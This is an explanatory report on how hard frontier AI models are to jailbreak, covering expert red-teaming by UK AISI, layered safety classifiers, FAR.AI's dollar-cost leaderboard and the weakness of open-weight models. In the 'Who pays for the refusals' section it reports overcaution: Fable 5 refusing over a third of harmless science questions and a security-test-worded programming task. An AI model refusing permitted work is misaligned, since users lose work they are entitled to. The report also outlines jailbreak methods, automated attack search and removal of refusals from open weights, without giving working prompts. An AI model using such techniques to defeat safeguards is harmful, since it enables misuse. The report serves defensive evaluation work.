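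The NCSC relies on organizations to notice and report attacks. The current hacking software is easy to detect, so the NCSC probably misses quieter attacks. An investigator who sees only the attack may not know whether it involved a jailbreak. AI companies can see the prompts, but only those sent to their own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic's data therefore probably understates what the most capable attackers do. Records of attacks also probably leave out people who gave up after a refusal, so it is hard to estimate how many attacks refusals prevent.

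## Have newer models become harder to break?

The best-defended models have become much harder to break, at least for the most dangerous kinds of request, but expert testers keep finding jailbreaks. A test that checks only whether a jailbreak exists doesn't measure how much effort it takes to find one. Suppose a customer needed ten minutes to get last year's bookshop assistant to reveal the ending of the detective novel, and needs seven hours with this year's. Such a test would score the two assistants the same, even though the extra time would deter most customers.

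### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its experts act as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. They count a jailbreak as strong if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. The experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

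An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading model. On another, released six months later, finding one took more than 7 hours, or about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

This comparison covers only two models, which AISI does not name and which may have come from different companies. It also depends on what was already public, because the 10-minute attack used a known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required the expert to invent a new attack. If someone published the new attack, others could copy it in minutes until the developer blocked it.

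Models that are well protected against biological misuse can still be easy to break on other harmful requests. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, that experts needed about 5 hours to break safeguards on biological requests but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. According to AISI, such gaps arise because developers build some monitoring models for a single category of misuse, and because categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block without disrupting ordinary users.

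Greater capability alone does not seem to make a model safer. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort developers put into defences. The competition tested agents from many companies over a few weeks, so the figure does not show whether any one company's models improve over time.

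AISI's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. Digital Watch reports in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that one they found for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. With GPT-5.6, they found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing up to its launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card.

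These experts have help that ordinary attackers lack. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, internal policies and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and have individual defences switched off. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer to break the safeguards, but there are far more outsiders, and they can share what they find.

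AISI also can't report on models it doesn't test. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

### How layered classifiers raised the cost

AISI credits much of the progress on biological requests to additional layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and block. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, including versions disguised with known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. If a new threat appears, the company can change the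 list and generate new examples.

An attacker must now write a prompt that gets the model to answer, looks harmless to the input classifier, and produces an answer that looks harmless to the output classifier. A role-play prompt may get the model to answer but do nothing to get past either classifier.

Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But this version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version increased refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Because the 3,000 hours were spent attacking the early version, they are not direct evidence of how well the later one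 resists jailbreaks. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a classifier-protected model in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs. Their classifier reads an answer together with the request, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be harmful in context. They also run a first check that takes little compute on every exchange, and send only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that takes more. Suppose the first check adds 1% to the compute needed for an answer, the second adds 25%, and 2% of exchanges go on to the second. The average added compute is then 1% + 0.02 × 25%, or 1.5%. The first check can use activations that the main model computes anyway.

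The new system used one-fortieth of the computing power needed to run the researchers' context-reading classifier on every exchange. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and the researchers report strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". It later got past Anthropic's classifier in tests by Zhu and colleagues. The best layered defences had therefore made universal jailbreaks harder to find but had not eliminated them. Automation can also replace some of the expert hours that AISI had been counting, although it needs repeated access to the live system, which gives the provider a chance to detect the attack.

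Developers now use automated search themselves. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The company also added classifiers that check the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse.

### Who pays for the refusals

An average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for particular users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports how Fable 5 scored on benchmarks run by the testing company Vals AI. When the older Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, the combined score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18%. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Fable must therefore have refused more than a third of these harmless science questions. Its overall score across all of Vals AI's tests barely changed,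 from 75.14% to 74.92%.

A biologist would get a very different impression of such a model than a novelist would. Because of the fallback, Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic, although the same underlying model without these safeguards is far better at tasks such as exploit development.

Developers can reduce this drawback by offering different models to different users. OpenAI has a separate model for security work, described in Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). With such a model, the developer relies less on recognising harmful requests and more on deciding who should have access.

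Fable 5.1 may also refuse less than Fable 5. In a programming test by Ruby on Rails (2026), the group behind a popular tool for building websites, Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a report from a security test. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report. This is only one task with a handful of runs.

### The price of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimated the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers split publicly known jailbreaks, and a few of their own, into 67 components. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more. Attacks that passed two rounds of screening were then tested on 72 harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the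 requests.

| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert designs | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

If a share q of random attacks is universal and trying one costs c dollars, an attacker will on average spend

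c/q

to find the first. On Grok 4.5, 63 successes in 1,000 means that about one attack in 16 was universal, so a cost of $58 implies less than $4 per attack. FAR.AI's full calculation also corrects for attacks that are nearly the same.

The $14,000, by contrast, is a lower limit. With no successes in 1,000 attempts, q could be zero, in which case no amount of money would be enough. It could also be as high as about 0.3%, because even then there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). FAR.AI based its limit on this kind of reasoning, so the figure partly reflects how long the researchers searched. If they tried 10,000 random attacks and still found nothing, the limit would rise about tenfold without any change in the models.

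In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI warns that the prices assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools and that finding no universal jailbreak for a model in the test doesn't certify it as secure. But FAR.AI describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area tested, which the technical report doesn't support. The report counts jailbreaks that work in at least one area, and none of the expert's designs was universal for biological requests on Grok 4.5. For cyberattacks alone, the estimated price was $24.

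The test also left out adaptive attacks, which the researchers considered too expensive to run on this scale. This explains why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol while AISI found some in every round before launch. AISI's experts could revise their attacks and had inside information, and OpenAI may have fixed what they found before FAR.AI ran its tests. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, 7 hours of expert work would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,000, so that limit shouldn't be applied to every method of breaking the model.

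A static test can also miss large differences between strong models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 either. But SC Media reports that Anthropic tested both models with an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and go back a step whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attack success rate was 56.6% on Opus 4.8 and 5.4% on Fable 5. Anthropic notes that most of the tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more realistic tasks.

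### Progress between versions

Anthropic's public model Fable 5 was harder to attack than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but it is less clear whether Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. However, the related Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* also reports that persuasive rewrites worked better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, though the Fable 5.1 tests used a newer attacking model.

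xAI's record is mixed too. In FAR.AI's tests, ten of the expert designs were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had a similar number of universal jailbreaks or more.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model itself, not the classifiers around it. If so, Sol's clean result in FAR.AI's test probably depended heavily on those classifiers, since the model alone failed to refuse 41% of requests in OpenAI's tests.

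OpenAI's system card for Astra says the company retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. The new attacks are better evidence of general robustness than the retests, but OpenAI chose and ran them itself.

Gray Swan, an outside tester, compares more recent models on questions it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 of them for a 50% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons, and about 49 for Astra.

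As defences have improved, the harm a jailbreak could enable has also grown. In December 2026, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* reported that both models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the result doesn't show how hard a jailbreak would be, but it does show what an attacker could gain from one. If the effort needed for a jailbreak rises 40-fold while its value to an attacker rises 100-fold, more people will have a reason to look for one.

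### A choice or an endless series of patches

FAR.AI concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. The most robust safeguards in its comparison came after more than a year of work on layered defences, and other companies could now copy those defences.

The gap between models tested in the same month is good evidence for this view, and so is a rapid change in the rankings published by F5, a company that sells security products. In August 2026, F5 (2026) ranked Grok 4.5 last and Fable 5 first. A later table in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third and Fable 5.1 seventh. F5 uses its own index, which may not match FAR.AI's, but a developer's ranking can evidently change a lot in a few months.

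FAR.AI's argument about known classes of attack is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers built their attacks almost entirely from known techniques, so any weakness they found was bound to involve one. Their results show that some developers had neglected available defences, but not that those defences would stop an attacker with a new technique.

The opposing view is that patching never ends. Davies describes attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. OpenAI's plans fit this view. It intends to keep running automated attacks for as long as GPT-5.6 is in use, and to reproduce, fix and retest each jailbreak that people report. AISI successfully attacked GPT-5.6 despite what was then OpenAI's most intensive safeguard testing.

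These views conflict less than they appear to, because one mainly concerns known attacks and the other concerns new ones. A patch is useful to the extent that it makes the next jailbreak take more effort. If the bookshop blocks one wording of a trick and a customer finds another in ten minutes, the bookshop has gained almost nothing. If it instead trains a classifier that recognises the whole family of tricks, the customer has to invent a new kind, which may take hours. AISI's comparison suggests that developers have sometimes achieved the second result for biological requests. For most other requests, there is weaker evidence that jailbreaks have come to take more effort.

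Anthropic appears to consider its current safeguards inadequate for future models. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Five months earlier, a single reported jailbreak had led to export controls on Fable 5. Even when a model does well in public comparisons, its developer may doubt that the same safeguards are strong enough for a more capable successor.

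### Open-weight models

Much of this progress depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without input or output classifiers. Users can also cheaply change the weights to remove the model's refusals, so they don't need to attack it through its inputs. The developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A company that offers an open-weight model through its own service can add outer safeguards there, but not every company does so effectively. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported attack success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every area tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model also worked on V4-Pro without changes. FAR.AI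 later used a jailbroken copy of V4-Pro to write harmful requests for its leaderboard, and used open-weight models to rate some of those requests because closed models often refused.

Open-weight models limit what strong safeguards on other models can achieve. Someone who can't get help from Fable 5 may try Grok or download a model instead. AISI estimates, based on outside data, that open models trail closed ones in capability by four to eight months. An open model may therefore have a dangerous ability within a year of the best closed model gaining it, and any user can remove the open model's safeguards.

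AISI still sees value in defending the leading models during that time. It calls the delay between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which defenders can use to prepare. For example, if a new model can find serious flaws in common software, its safeguards may give programmers a few months to fix the flaws before attackers can find them with an open model. The buffer is shorter if attackers can jailbreak the leading model easily, or if another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards.

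Developers of open-weight models could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. AISI cites early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. A jailbreak can't bring out knowledge the model never acquired, but it remains unclear how precisely developers can target what they remove. The approach seems harder to apply to cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge to find flaws.
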